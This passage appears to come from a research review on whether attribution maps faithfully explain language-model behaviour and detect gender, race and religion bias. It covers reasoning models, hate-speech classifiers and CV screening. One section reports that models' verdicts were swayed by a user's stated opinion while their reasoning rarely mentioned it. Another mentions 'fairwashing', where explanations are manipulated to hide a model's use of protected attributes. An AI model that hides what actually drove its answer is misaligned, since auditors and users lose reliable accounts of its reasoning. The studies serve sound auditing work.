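Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Model Reasoning Through Behavioral Counterfactuals*, tested directly whether attribution scores predict ablation results in a reasoning model. They gave Gemma-4-E4B-it and an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model stories in which people describe a conflict, and asked whether the author was in the wrong. In half of the prompts, the user added that they thought the author was in the wrong but were curious what the model thought. This lowered both models' accuracy,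 measured against the judgements of an online community, yet few responses mentioned the suggestion. (The researchers found mentions by searching for keywords, so they may have missed some.)

To isolate the effect of the suggestion, the researchers kept each response fixed, ran the model over it with and without the suggestion in the prompt, and compared the next-token probabilities at every position. They then trained a small network to edit the model's internal activity near its middle layer so that the probabilities from one prompt would match those from the other. On the DeepSeek model, the edits removed 47.8 percent of the difference. A network trained to match the internal activity instead of the probabilities removed only 20.4 percent, and on Gemma it increased the difference.

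Each position in the prompt and response has its own edit. Im and colleagues used integrated gradients, with no edits as the baseline, to score how much each edit helped match the probabilities. For the ablation test, they set one edit to zero, left the others in place and reran the later layers. For each response, they did this at the five positions with the largest scores and at five chosen at random.

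| | Gemma | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without the suggestion | 76.2% | 72.3% |
| Accuracy with the suggestion | 72.6% | 62.5% |
| Responses found to mention it, out of 500 | 4 | 113 |
| Median correlation with ablation: integrated gradients | 0.58 | 0.68 |
| Median correlation with ablation: RelP, another gradient-based method | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| Correlation with ablation: size of the edit | 0.36 | 0.53 |

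Integrated gradients did clearly better than RelP and somewhat better than the size of each edit. But choosing the positions this way makes a high correlation easier to get. If the five largest scores are all positive, a map that correctly separates those positions from the five random ones, but puts each group in random order, would still have an average rank correlation of 0.76. The medians of 0.58 and 0.68 therefore don't show that the map can rank the important positions among themselves. When Im and colleagues included every position in ten random responses per model, the correlation was lower. They suspect that most positions have such small scores that noise largely determines their order.

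Many of the highest scores were on tokens with little meaning. In Gemma's maps, 29.5 percent of four-space indents were among the top 5 percent of scores, as were 23.1 percent of double line breaks. Words from the question, such as "wrong" and "author", also scored highly in both models. The question came right after the suggestion, so its positions could hold information about the suggestion. Im and colleagues suspected that the model was using these positions to carry the suggestion's influence. An auditor who saw a high score on an indent might instead dismiss it as an error or conclude that the model relies on formatting.

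The map couldn't settle this, partly because it explained the added edits and not the original model. The researchers then used activation patching on the unedited model. They replaced its internal activity at the question and at the whitespace or punctuation with the activity from the run with the other prompt. This removed 16.2 percent of the difference in Gemma's probabilities and 19.3 percent in DeepSeek's. Patching the same number of random positions consistently removed much less. The map had identified positions that matter, but more than 80 percent of the suggestion's effect remained.

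Small changes at these positions can alter the reasoning in ways that are hard to notice. In one story, the author complained about a flight delay in front of the flight attendants. An edit at a single indent, meant to imitate removing the suggestion, made Gemma more likely to describe the author as "unfairly" treated and less likely to write "dismissed". The experiment covers only one kind of suggestion, and because the response was fixed, it doesn't show how often such changes would lead to a different verdict. Still, it means that a high internal score on a line break in a CV could come from the applicant's name just before it. An auditor could test this by swapping the name.

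### When blocking the reasoning misleads

Ablation tests of reasoning can be wrong as well. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, compared several measures of whether a model's answer really depends on its written reasoning. One measure blocks the answer's attention to the reasoning and records how much the answer probabilities change:

KL[p(answer | prompt, reasoning) ‖ p(answer | prompt)].

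A larger change should mean that the model depends more on its reasoning. A gradient-based alternative computes each token's gradient norm and the share of the total that falls on the reasoning.

Jia and colleagues tried the measures on Qwen3-8B and a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, using questions where adding a hint had changed the model's answer. Four other language models judged that the reasoning acknowledged the hint's influence 89.4 percent of the time for Qwen and 54.3 percent for DeepSeek, so the researchers expected Qwen to score as more faithful. It did on the gradient-based measures, but DeepSeek scored as more faithful on the blocking measure, and the difference was statistically significant.

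Redundancy may explain part of this. If Qwen writes that the hint favours B and then answers B, the hint appears in both the prompt and the reasoning. Blocking attention to the reasoning leaves the copy in the prompt, so the answer may barely change, much as in the either-cue model. Blocking attention also puts the model in a state that probably never occurred in training.

The result isn't strong evidence that gradients are generally better. With only two models to rank, random guessing would have ranked them correctly half the time. The gradient share is also a sum over tokens, so longer reasoning tends to raise it. And acknowledging a hint is not the same as depending on the reasoning, so the blocking measure may have correctly ranked the models by how much they depend on their reasoning. A safer way to test whether the hint matters is to remove it from the prompt and let the model write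 its reasoning again, since this removes the hint from both the prompt and the reasoning.

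## Can a map show that a model relies on gender, race or religion named in the text?

When a text names someone's gender, race or religion, an auditor can swap the word for another group's and see whether the output changes. The result can then serve as the correct answer for checking a map of the same text. Wang and colleagues tested 16 kinds of map this way on five language models used for hate speech detection. Some kinds identified fairly well which individual predictions a swap would change most, but none reliably identified the fairest of several models.

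### Comparing scores with swaps

The comments came from two public collections, Civil Comments and Jigsaw. Each comment mentioned one of seven groups: Black people, white people, women, men, Christians, Muslims or Jews. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa to label the comments toxic or non-toxic, and prompted Llama3.2-3B-Instruct, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B to do the same. They also made versions of these models using standard methods for reducing bias, such as training on copies of the comments with the group swapped or adding an instruction not to rely on stereotypes.

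The 16 kinds of map came from 11 methods. Four of these (the gradient, gradient times input, DeepLIFT and integrated gradients) had one variant that averages over the embedding dimensions and another that takes the L2 norm, which has no sign. Occlusion also had a signed and an unsigned variant.

For each map, the researchers took the sensitive-token score, meaning the score with the largest absolute value among the sensitive tokens. From the swap, they calculated the individual unfairness of the prediction:

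IU(x) = |f(x) − average of f(x′)|.

Here f is the probability of the label the model originally chose, x′ is the comment rewritten for another group, and the average covers all the other groups. Suppose a model labels "My Muslim neighbours are noisy" non-toxic with a probability of 0.80, and the probability is 0.90 with "Christian" and 0.84 with "Jewish". The last two average 0.87, so the individual unfairness is 0.07.

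For religion, this formula can miss an effect because it averages before taking the absolute value. If the probability were 0.80 for the original text and 0.90 and 0.70 after the two swaps, the individual unfairness would be zero, although each swap changes the output by 10 points. For race and gender there is only one other group, so changes can't cancel out.

On average, the swaps changed the probabilities only slightly. On Civil Comments, BERT's probabilities changed by an average of 3.17 points for race, 0.66 for gender and 1.27 for religion. Qwen3-4B's changed by an average of 2.55 points for race, 2.41 for gender and 3.32 for religion.

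Wang and colleagues then correlated the sensitive-token scores with individual unfairness, separately for each group and each predicted label, and averaged the absolute values of the correlations. The table shows the results for race on Civil Comments, along with each map's comprehensiveness, which is the drop in the model's confidence when the top-scored tokens are masked.

| Method | BERT: correlation with swaps | BERT: comprehensiveness | Qwen3-4B: correlation with swaps | Qwen3-4B: comprehensiveness |
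|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0.62 | 13.16 | 0.27 | 20.05 |
| Occlusion, sign removed | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 22.48 |
| Gradient, L2 norm | 0.50 | 4.82 | 0.32 | 12.30 |
| Gradient, average | 0.06 | 0.77 | 0.06 | 11.41 |
| Gradient times input, L2 norm | 0.49 | 4.89 | 0.32 | 12.35 |
| Gradient times input, average | 0.30 | 7.44 | 0.17 | 9.99 |
| Integrated gradients, L2 norm | 0.57 | 4.81 | 0.25 | 12.33 |
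| Integrated gradients, average | 0.45 | 10.68 | 0.04 | 14.21 |
| Attention | 0.62 | 4.50 | 0.14 | 10.34 |
| Attention rollout | 0.59 | 4.37 | 0.02 | 9.04 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.21 | 5.99 | 0.02 | 11.49 |
| DecompX (BERT and RoBERTa only) | 0.40 | 16.08 | | |

### Flagging individual predictions

Occlusion and the L2 variants did well most consistently across models and kinds of bias. Attention matched occlusion on BERT but did much worse on Qwen3-4B. Because of the absolute values, even random scores would get a correlation of roughly 0.03 on a few thousand comments, so KernelSHAP and attention rollout gave no useful information about Qwen3-4B.

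It makes sense that occlusion works here, because the effect of swapping one group's word for another's is the difference between the effects of deleting each word, and occlusion measures one of those effects. If deleting "white" hardly matters, deleting "Black" has nearly the same effect as swapping it for "white". The L2 variants probably did better than the averages because individual unfairness has no direction, and a map that averages has to get the sign of each contribution right.

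In a simpler test, Wang and colleagues ranked Qwen3-4B's 4,000 predictions for the race comments by the L2 norm of the gradient at the sensitive token and flagged the top half. They compared this with two ways of asking a language model. In one, the model judged whether the prediction was biased. In the other, it picked the five words it judged most influential, and the researchers flagged the prediction if a sensitive token was among them.

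| How predictions were flagged | Number flagged | Average unfairness, flagged | Average unfairness, not flagged | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top half by gradient, L2 norm | 2,000 | 5.02 | 0.09 | 0.194 |
| Judgement by Qwen3-4B | 86 | 0.065 | 2.59 | |
| Five words chosen by Qwen3-4B | 2,063 | 3.55 | 1.49 | 0.104 |
| Judgement by GPT-OSS-120B | 399 | 4.42 | 2.35 | 0.051 |
| Five words chosen by GPT-OSS-120B | 2,153 | 3.33 | 1.65 | 0.092 |

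The gradient separated the two halves far better than either language model did. Qwen3-4B's own judgements were misleading, since the predictions it labelled biased changed less than the rest.

The gap between 5.02 and 0.09 can occur with a correlation of only 0.194 if a few predictions change a lot and most barely change. Suppose 160 of the 2,000 flagged predictions change by 60 points, the other 1,840 change by 0.2 points, and the unflagged ones change by 0.09. The flagged half then averages 5.0 points, but the correlation between being flagged and individual unfairness is only about 0.21. In this example, 92 percent of the flagged predictions are false alarms.

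The unflagged half is more informative. With an average of 0.09 points, the changes in all 2,000 predictions add up to less than 200 points, so at most three of them can have changed by 50 points or more. For this model and these comments, a low gradient at the sensitive token was good evidence that a swap would change little, while a high gradient was only a reason to try the swap. (This could fail for comments that name a group twice, because redundant cues can have gradients near zero.)

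Some of the separation may also come from the model's confidence rather than the sensitive word. When a model is almost certain, the gradient of its probability is close to zero at every token, and swapping the word is unlikely to change the probability much either. The half of the predictions with the largest gradients could then be the half the model is less certain about. Wang and colleagues found that raw scores worked better than normalised ones, which fits this explanation, because normalising removes differences in the overall size of the scores. An auditor could test this by flagging the least confident half of the predictions without a map and comparing the results.

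### What the maps cost

Wang and colleagues timed the maps on an 80-gigabyte H100 graphics processor. With Qwen3-4B, a gradient map took 0.24 seconds per comment, KernelSHAP 1.37, integrated gradients 1.78 and occlusion 4.20. Integrated gradients also needed two processors and about 102 gigabytes of memory in total. With BERT, a gradient map took 0.026 seconds and occlusion 0.33.

The swap test was probably faster than any of the maps that worked well on Qwen3-4B. Progressive inference, a method the researchers ran in a single-pass version, took 0.07 seconds, so a swap between two groups, which takes two forward passes, should take about 0.14 seconds. A swap also needs only the model's outputs, whereas a gradient map needs access to its internals. An auditor who already has the words for both groups has little reason to use a map instead.

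A map is more useful when the list of words is incomplete. In one experiment, the researchers scored only the pronouns "he", "his", "him", "she" and "her", but measured unfairness by swapping a vocabulary of 222 words for each gender. The correlations hardly changed. But the list still has to include at least one word that appears in the text.

### Choosing the fairest model

Next, Wang and colleagues tested whether the scores could rank models by fairness. They ranked the original and bias-reduced versions of each model against one another, with seven versions each of BERT and RoBERTa and four of each larger model. To rank the versions, they averaged the absolute scores of the sensitive tokens over a validation set of 500 comments for race, 500 for gender or 200 for religion. They then compared this ranking with a ranking by average individual unfairness on the test set.

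For comparison, Wang and colleagues ran the swap test on the same validation comments and ranked the models by the results. On the larger models, this ranking exactly matched the one on the test set. Some maps did well for one kind of bias, but none consistently matched the swap test at ranking the models or finding the fairest one. The maps also often take more computation than the swap test, so Wang and colleagues recommend against using them for this purpose.

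A score that works within one model can still be unreliable for comparing models, because the same score may not mean the same thing in both. Suppose three comments have the following results in two models.

| | Model A: score | Model A: effect of swap | Model B: score | Model B: effect of swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comment 1 | 0.2 | 2 points | 0.1 | 4 points |
| Comment 2 | 0.4 | 4 points | 0.2 | 8 points |
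| Comment 3 | 0.6 | 6 points | 0.3 | 12 points |

In each model the scores correlate perfectly with the effects of the swaps, so an auditor could use them to find the worst predictions. But model B is twice as unfair as model A, and its scores are half as high.

Wang and colleagues suggest that methods for reducing bias change a model's behavior and therefore its maps. For example, training a model with random parts of it switched off could make it less sensitive to a missing word, which would lower its occlusion scores even if it treated the groups exactly as before. The same problem would affect an auditor who applied one cut-off, such as a score of 0.3, to every company's model.

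The maps also could not predict differences between groups in accuracy, false alarms or missed toxic comments. But the same differences measured on the validation set predicted them no better than chance, which suggests that these measures were too noisy to predict.

*On the Interplay between Fairness and Explainability*, an earlier paper by Brandl, Bugliarello and Chalkidis (2023), compared text classifiers trained to be fairer with classifiers trained to give explanations that people find plausible. It found that fairness and explainability were unrelated. Wang and colleagues tested a different property from plausibility, but in both studies an auditor who picked the model with the better-looking maps would not reliably have picked the fairer one.

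### Lowering the scores during training

A developer can also use the scores to change a model. Wang and colleagues added a penalty to the loss that they minimised in training:

L = L_task + αL_debias,

where L_task measures mistakes on the task, L_debias is the average size of the scores on the sensitive tokens, and α sets the strength of the penalty. They tried several strengths and kept the one that gave the best balance of accuracy and fairness on the validation set.

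The penalty reduced some biases but not others. It most consistently narrowed the gap between groups in the share of toxic comments that the model missed. Penalising integrated gradients for race in BERT cut this gap from 8.85 to 2.14 points and average individual unfairness from 3.64 to 2.98. However, the gap in accuracy rose from 1.63 to 3.34 points, and the gap in false alarms from 1.04 to 3.34. Overall accuracy fell by at most 1 point.

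A preliminary experiment combined the penalty on gradient times input with training on swapped copies of the comments, and reduced average individual unfairness for race to 0.001 points. That number means little without the model's accuracy, since a model that gave every comment the same probability would have zero unfairness.

Training can also lower the scores without making the model fairer. In *Challenges in Applying Explainability Methods to Improve the Fairness of NLP Models* (2022), Balkır, Kiritchenko and colleagues warned of "fairwashing", in which someone manipulates explanations to hide a model's use of protected attributes. Wang and colleagues therefore repeated their detection test on BERT models trained with the penalty. Occlusion and most L2 variants still identified the predictions that a swap would change. Attention maps became much worse at this, especially when the penalty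 was applied to attention.

This result is less reassuring than it sounds, because a correlation doesn't depend on the overall size of the scores. If training divided every sensitive-token score by ten and left the effects of the swaps alone, the correlation would stay the same, but an auditor who looked only at the size of the scores would conclude that the model had become much fairer. The researchers also trained these models only to be fairer, so the test doesn't show how reliable the maps would be if a company were trying to hide something.

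### Why better ablation results didn't mean better detection

Wang and colleagues found no clear link between how well a map scores on comprehensiveness and sufficiency and how well it detects bias. On BERT, DecompX had the highest comprehensiveness, but eight other methods in the table above had higher correlations with swaps. On Qwen3-4B, the averaged version of integrated gradients had the third-highest comprehensiveness but a correlation of 0.04.

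In their figures, the link between comprehensiveness and bias detection seems to depend on the model. Across the 15 methods tested on each model, the rank correlation was −0.04 for BERT and 0.56 for Qwen3-4B. The Qwen3-4B figure is quite uncertain because there are so few methods and many are closely related, but it is too high to conclude that the two are always unrelated.

Wang and colleagues give two reasons why a map's comprehensiveness and sufficiency results can disagree with how well it detects bias. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency depend on the scores of all the tokens, while detecting bias depends only on the scores of the sensitive ones. A map could rank every insult in a comment correctly and still be wrong about "Muslim". The tests also change the text in different ways, since comprehensiveness and sufficiency mask words and the bias test swaps them.

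Occlusion on BERT shows a further reason. Removing the sign from the scores cut comprehensiveness from 13.16 to 0.79 but slightly improved the correlation with swaps, even though the signed and unsigned maps come from the same deletions. Without the sign, words that count against the model's answer can rank at the top, and masking them makes the model more confident. This sharply lowers comprehensiveness, but it does no harm when the question is only how much a swap changes the output.

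Comprehensiveness also compares words within one comment, whereas bias detection compares one word across many comments. Suppose "Black" is the third most important word in two comments, but swapping it changes the output by 20 points in one and not at all in the other. A map that ranked the words perfectly in both comments would get the top comprehensiveness score, but an auditor couldn't tell from the ranks alone which prediction to investigate.

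Faithfulness still matters in an audit. A map's correlation with the effects of swaps tests its faithfulness for the particular change the auditor cares about. An auditor should choose a map by how well it predicts those effects and give little weight to its results on general tests.

### What people could see in the maps

Wang and colleagues asked six people to judge bias from maps of 48 race-related comments that BERT or Qwen3-4B had labeled correctly. For each comment, participants decided whether it was toxic, then saw three maps, either all with signs or all without. They rated how easy each map was to interpret, from 1 to 5, and how much the model's prediction seemed to rely on racial bias.

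| Map | Correlation of bias ratings with individual unfairness | Ease of interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, sign removed | 0.433 | 2.92 |
| Attention | 0.402 | 2.26 |
| Occlusion | 0.342 | 2.78 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.254 | 2.52 |
| Gradient times input, L2 norm | 0.123 | 3.18 |
| Gradient times input, average | −0.078 | 2.44 |

The map that people found easiest to interpret was one of the least helpful for finding bias. Four of the six participants said that maps without signs helped them more. But the differences between methods are uncertain. If each comment counts once, the 95 percent interval is about 0.17 to 0.64 for the correlation of 0.433, and about −0.17 to 0.39 for the correlation of 0.123. No one rated bias without a map, so we can't tell from the study whether the maps helped more than reading the comment and the model's answer alone.

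### What the experiments left out

Wang and colleagues removed comments that refer to a group with slurs, reasonably, because a slur can be direct evidence of toxicity. They also removed comments that mention more than one group in the same category. An auditor of a real moderation system would see many comments of both kinds. Wang and colleagues left out reasoning models because most of the attribution in the maps went to the model's intermediate steps instead of the comment. Every comment they tested named the group, so the results don't cover texts where the group is only implied.

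A few other experiments suggest that the detection result isn't limited to hate speech. Occlusion and the L2 variants also did well when two of the models judged the sentiment of 1,000 tweets mentioning men or women. But judging whether to interview an applicant is a different task, with much longer texts and more cues to gender.

For hate speech, it is also debatable whether every effect of a swap is "unfairness". A remark that plays on a stereotype about one religion can be hateful about that religion but merely odd about another, so a good model may have to change its answer. Swapping "she" for "he" in a CV raises this problem much less often.

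### Are maps equally good for women and men?

Even if attribution maps are accurate on average, they might be less accurate for one group. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a survey, argues that researchers should study this possible gap separately from the fairness of predictions.

*GECOBench* (Wilming, Dox and colleagues, 2026) provides a dataset that helps with such comparisons. The researchers took 1,610 sentences from Wikipedia's plot summaries of well-known books and wrote a female, a male and a non-binary version of each, such as "She touches the heart of her Aunt" and "He touches the heart of his Uncle". BERT had to identify the version. Since the versions of a sentence differ only in their gender words, a correct map should highlight those words, and the researchers calculated the share of the total score that those words received. In a second dataset,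 they changed only the words for the grammatical subject of the sentence, so "Aunt" did not change.

Many methods gave the right words more than a quarter of the total score on the first dataset, but most gave them less than a quarter on the second. These shares are low, given that gender words can make up a large part of a sentence. In the sentence about the aunt, three of the seven words mark gender, so scoring every word equally would give those three 43 percent. Integrated gradients was consistently among the better methods for BERT.

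The shares rose when the researchers retrained BERT's embeddings, although some of the models were about equally accurate with and without retraining. The researchers conclude that the original embeddings carry gender bias from BERT's training data, which leads maps to highlight words like "kitchen". That may be right, but the shares alone aren't enough to tell whether BERT responded to "kitchen" or the map was wrong. Deleting the word and checking whether the output changes would test this.

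A baseline that correlates words with labels, without using the model, scored highest on this benchmark. The benchmark therefore measures how well a map finds the words that are informative in the data, which aren't necessarily the words a particular model uses. The two sets of words should mostly coincide for a model that is over 99 percent accurate, but may not for a less accurate one.

Dhaini, Erdogan and colleagues (2025), in *Gender Bias in Explainability*, tested whether maps are equally good for the male and female sentences. They also used sentences about stereotypes and short descriptions of criminal defendants. They applied six attribution methods to BERT, TinyBERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and FairBERTa, which its developers trained to treat genders more equally. They evaluated the maps with seven measures, covering faithfulness, how concentrated the scores are, and how much a map changes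 when the input changes slightly.

Of 5,040 comparisons between male and female texts, 72.4 percent showed a statistically significant difference, where chance alone would produce about 5 percent. In 54.8 percent of the comparisons, the difference was at least 0.2 standard deviations, which is a modest threshold. At exactly 0.2, a randomly chosen text from the higher-scoring group would score higher than one from the other group about 56 percent of the time.

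The differences persisted when Dhaini and colleagues trained BERT and GPT-2 from scratch on the gender sentences alone. They conclude that the attribution methods themselves contribute to the disparity. But a model can treat two groups differently even without bias in its training data, because it still has to give an answer when the gender word is missing. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.99 to the correct gender when it sees "she" or "he", and 0.70 to "male" when the pronoun is masked.

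| Sentence | Probability of the correct gender | Probability after masking the pronoun | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| With "she" | 0.99 | 0.30 | 0.69 |
| With "he" | 0.99 | 0.70 | 0.29 |

A map that gives the whole score to the pronoun is exactly right for both sentences, but its comprehensiveness would be more than twice as high for the female sentence. Dhaini and colleagues also found that, for a given model, faithfulness scores were often better for the same gender across attribution methods. This suggests that which gender gets the better scores depends more on the model than on the method.

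The differences were less frequent on some measures when gender mattered less to the task. On the "soft" measures of faithfulness, which mask tokens only partly, more than 95 percent of comparisons were significant for the gender sentences, but fewer than 40 percent were for the descriptions of defendants. On ordinary comprehensiveness and sufficiency, 63 percent of comparisons were still significant for the descriptions of defendants.

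The study gives auditors good reason to check a map separately for each group. If a gradient score above 0.1 catches most of the unfair predictions about men, the same cut-off might still miss many about women. Running swaps in both directions would reveal such a difference and would also avoid the problem of the masked pronoun.

### Earlier doubts

In 2022, Balkır and colleagues reviewed the field and found only a handful of studies that used explanations to look for social bias in language models. Nearly all concerned hate speech, and most showed maps of only a few examples. In *A Critical Survey on Fairness Benefits of Explainable AI*, Deck, Schoeffer and colleagues (2023) sorted the wider literature's claims about how explanations might help fairness into seven types. The experiments by Wang and colleagues support separating these claims, since whether explanations helped depended on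 whether they were used to detect biased predictions, choose a model or reduce bias in training.

One of Balkır and colleagues' objections is that a map explains one prediction, so it was unclear how an auditor should choose which predictions to examine or draw a general conclusion from them. When the text names the group, an auditor can score thousands of texts automatically and swap words in the highest-scoring ones, which solves the problem of choosing. Drawing a general conclusion remains a problem, because average scores did not reliably show which model was fairer.

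Another objection is that people may not recognise a bias when a map shows it. In Balkır and colleagues' example, a model wrongly flags posts in which members of a group use a reclaimed slur for themselves. A map that highlights the slur would look like a good justification to anyone who didn't know about this usage. Wang and colleagues excluded slurs, so their results don't address this case.

Balkır and colleagues' most basic concern is that passing such a test would not show that a model is fair. Auditors mostly use maps to check whether a model uses words like "she", which treats ignoring those words as the goal. Critics have long objected to this goal in model design, where it is called "fairness through unawareness". A screening model's maps could give every pronoun a score of zero, and its decisions could stay the same when pronouns are swapped, while it still rejects more women because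 of other words in their CVs.

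## What if the protected attribute is only implied by other words?

A CV without a name or pronouns can still suggest an applicant's gender through hobbies, colleges, job titles and phrasing. Attribution maps are weakest here because each cue usually has only a small effect.

Suppose a map explains the logit for rejecting an applicant. The word "trainee" has the highest score, 0.20, and twenty other words, including "netball" and "volunteered", score 0.02 each. If the colours are scaled to the highest score, the twenty words look almost white. But if the effects are additive, deleting all twenty lowers the logit by 0.40, twice as much as deleting "trainee". An auditor who tested the twenty words one at a time would probably dismiss each of them, because deleting a random word can easily change the logit by 0.02.

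Adding up the scores of the whole group helps. If each score has an independent error of about 0.02, the total for twenty words has an error of about 0.09, well below 0.40. But the auditor has to choose the words without looking at their scores, because choosing words for their high scores would inflate the total.

An attribution score for "netball" doesn't show whether the model treated the word as a sport or as a sign that the applicant is a woman. An auditor could test this by varying the sport and the stated gender separately, using women's and men's netball teams and women's and men's basketball teams. If the output changes with the sport but not with the stated gender, gender is the less likely explanation. The test isn't conclusive, since a model may respond differently to a stated gender than to an implied one.

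*Measuring Fairness of Text Classifiers via Prediction Sensitivity* (2022) combines two maps to look for proxies. One measures how much each word influences the prediction, and the other how much gender information the word carries. The second map highlighted "she" and "woman", but also "social" and "architecture". A word that scores highly on both maps is worth testing, but a model could use "architecture" only because it describes the person's work.

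People also find proxies hard to recognise in an explanation. In *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2023) showed 350 people loan applications with predictions from a biased model. Some saw the applicant's gender and others saw the university. The model counted attending a women's college against the applicant. Charts of each feature's influence helped people notice the bias when they saw gender, but not when they saw the university. Participants became more likely to call the model unfair after learning both that it was biased and which colleges were mostly female.

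### Removing names and pronouns

In *Bias in Bios*, De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) studied implied gender in 397,340 online biographies of people in 28 occupations. They trained three kinds of classifier to predict a person's occupation from the biography, leaving out the sentence that named the occupation. They then deleted first names, pronouns and titles such as "Ms" and retrained the classifiers.

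For each occupation, *Bias in Bios* compared the shares of women and men that a classifier identified correctly. With names and pronouns included, the simplest classifier recognised 71 percent of male surgeons and 54.5 percent of female surgeons. Women were 14.6 percent of the surgeons but 11.6 percent of those it recognised, so a recruiter who relied on it would have made the imbalance worse.

Deleting the names, pronouns and titles narrowed these gaps without much change in accuracy, but some remained very large. The correlation between an occupation's gap and its share of women fell only from 0.85 to 0.74 for the simplest classifier, and by similar amounts for the others. New classifiers trained to predict gender from the altered biographies were right 65.5 to 68.2 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance.

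When De-Arteaga and colleagues used attention weights to look for proxies for gender, the top words were obvious ones they hadn't deleted: "women", "husband", "mother", "woman" and "female". The occupation classifier's attention to "women" increased after they removed the pronouns. This suggests that the classifier had switched to another cue, although deleting "women" and checking the predictions would be stronger evidence. De-Arteaga and colleagues concluded that deleting every word correlated with gender would not be feasible.

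For classifiers trained with first names, pronouns and titles, they also removed the names and swapped the pronouns and titles for the other gender's. This changed 4.6 to 12.2 percent of the predictions. As they point out, the result shows only what the classifier would predict if these words were changed. If the person were of the other gender, other things in the biography might be different too.

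Deleting gender words is enough on an artificially biased version of the same data, which contains only nurses and professors. In its training texts, gender perfectly predicts profession. A simple classifier trained on a small language model's internal activity was 63 percent accurate on balanced test data. Deleting pronouns and gendered titles from the training texts raised accuracy to 86.5 percent, or 93.7 percent for a classifier that used an earlier layer.

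The two results are compatible. Nurses and professors write about such different work that a classifier hardly needs weak gender cues once the pronouns are gone. With 28 occupations, it has to separate similar ones, such as physicians and surgeons, so weak cues become more useful. A method that works on the two-occupation version may therefore not work on real CVs.

Parasurama and Sedoc (2021), in *Degendering Resumes for Fair Algorithmic Resume Screening*, show how widely gender cues can spread across a résumé. They matched 174,000 men's résumés with 174,000 women's from applicants with similar experience, education and skills. They removed names, hobbies and words like "waitress", then trained a language model to predict gender from the remaining text. Finally, they used SHAP to find the most informative words and removed those from the test résumés.

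| Top words removed | AUROC for predicting gender |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.82 |
| 100 | 0.81 |
| 1,000 | 0.78 |
| 10,000 | 0.72 |
| 20,000 | 0.64 |
| 40,000 | 0.54 |

Removing the 100 words that SHAP ranked highest made almost no difference. A separate screening model kept its accuracy until the gender model's AUROC fell to about 0.7, but removing more words after that also removed useful information. Even the last row may understate the gender information left, because Parasurama and Sedoc didn't retrain the gender model after each removal, and a retrained model might have found other cues.

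### Which parts of a CV give the attribute away?

Removing whole categories of words is more practical than removing thousands of single words. In *Invisible Signals*, Buyreu Real (2025) ran twelve such experiments for each of four attributes on more than 900 real résumés. Words about occupations mainly revealed gender, and place names revealed perceived origin. The models couldn't predict religion or sexual orientation, perhaps because the data contained too few examples. These experiments test what a classifier can infer from a résumé, but they don't test whether a screening model uses that information.

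In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) wrote 100 résumés for jobs in Singapore and made 40 versions of each, with languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies typical of men or women from four ethnic groups. They asked Gemini 3 Flash to guess each applicant's gender and ethnicity. For gender, the F1 score, which is 1 for perfect guesses, was 0.474 when only the languages were visible. It rose to 0.774 with activities, 0.861 with volunteering and 0.980 with hobbies. The information about gender was spread across the categories, so an attribution map of only one would have missed much of it.

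For ethnicity, removing the hobbies, volunteering and activities left the score near 0.97, and then removing the languages lowered it to 0.130. Because the languages were always removed last, this doesn't show that only languages matter. The other categories could have been redundant, like the cues in the either-cue model.

Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Beyond the Name*, tested this by giving all 620 of their Australian résumés the same language, English. Nine models still identified the intended background 75.7 percent of the time on average. Their accuracy was 100 percent when the cues were explicit, but only 8.6 to 69.0 percent when they were faint. The languages in the Singapore study therefore probably hid the effect of the other categories.

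The two studies reached different conclusions about hiring outcomes. Tan and colleagues found that 18 models tended to favour résumés with Chinese and Caucasian markers over those with Malay and Indian ones. When a model compared each résumé with a version that had no markers, the win rates of the best- and worst-treated groups differed by 6.5 percentage points on average. Chen and Xiao found that scores for minority applicants differed from those for Anglo applicants by less than 0.13 points out of 100.

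Different groups, jobs and models may explain part of the disagreement. Results can also depend on whether the models are allowed to declare a tie. When Chen and Xiao made models choose between two résumés, minority applicants appeared, by one measure, to be selected only 0.39 times as often as Anglo applicants. The difference disappeared once the models could declare a tie, and most models then declared one at least 94 percent of the time. Tan and colleagues allowed ties, so a forced choice doesn't explain their result.

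Some markers may also be relevant to the job, since a robotics club can suggest technical skill. Tan and colleagues checked this by changing only the stated language, for jobs that didn't require a particular language. The version associated with Chinese applicants still won most often in all four models they tested. Job relevance is therefore unlikely to explain the whole pattern, although this result doesn't show that the models represented ethnicity internally.

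### Separating qualifications from names and addresses

If a model gives men higher scores on average, the difference could come from their qualifications, from other cues to gender, or from both. *PopResume* (Yu, Park and Moon, 2026) estimates these two effects separately. It uses 60,884 résumés for five occupations, generated from US population data so that education, experience, names and addresses vary with gender and race roughly as they do among real workers.

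Let s(x, b, r) be the average score when applicants have gender x, the qualifications they would have with gender b, and the names and addresses they would have with gender r. With W for women and M for men, the total effect is

total = s(M, M, M) − s(W, W, W).

It is the sum of three parts:

direct = s(M, W, W) − s(W, W, W),

qualifications = ½[s(M, M, M) − s(M, W, M)] + ½[s(M, M, W) − s(M, W, W)],

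names and addresses = ½[s(M, M, M) − s(M, M, W)] + ½[s(M, W, M) − s(M, W, W)].

Like Shapley values, the last two formulas average over both orders of changing the qualifications and the names and addresses. Suppose s(W, W, W) and s(M, W, W) are both 70, s(M, M, W) is 72, s(M, W, M) is 68 and s(M, M, M) is 70. Men's qualifications then raise the score by 2 points, and their names and addresses lower it by 2. The total effect is zero, so an auditor who compared only average scores would see no problem.

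Yu and colleagues examined 120 combinations of model, occupation, résumé format and protected attribute. In 53 of them, qualifications had a significant effect, and so did names or addresses. In 6, an indirect effect offset a significant direct effect, so the total effect was not significant. In another 6, names and addresses were the only significant path.

Yu and colleagues found a significant direct effect in 49 of 80 combinations where the résumé didn't state the attribute. This result is harder to interpret, because a model that sees only the résumé can respond to gender only through something in it. They suggest that models infer gender from names or education, but those seem to belong to the other two paths. They also merged some categories before estimating the effects, so part of the "direct" effect may come from information lost in the merging.

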